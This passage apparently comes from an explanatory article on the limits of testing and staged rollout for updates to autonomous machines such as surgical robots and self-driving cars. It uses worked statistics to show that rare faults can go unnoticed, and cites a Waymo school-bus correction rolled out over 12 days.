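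The plan depends on the quality of those tests. If the old version picks the wrong duct in 3 of 1,000 recordings and the new one does so in 6 of 1,000 in actual use, the new version still has about a 15% chance of making three or fewer mistakes in a test of 1,000. Tests can also miss how a change affects the rest of the system. In the case of the school-bus fault, an engineer who had planned a change to traffic prediction might have tested the predictions thoroughly without checking how they would affect a car waiting for a bus.

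Manufacturers can reduce the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first and keeping the old version ready to restore. Waymo installed its school-bus correction in stages over 12 days. A gradual release can reveal an obvious fault, such as a robot dropping every third clip, before most patients encounter it. It is much less useful for detecting a small increase in a rare fault. If a tenth of the robots received the new version and did 600 operations a year, it would take about five years to notice that the rate of wrong choices had doubled.
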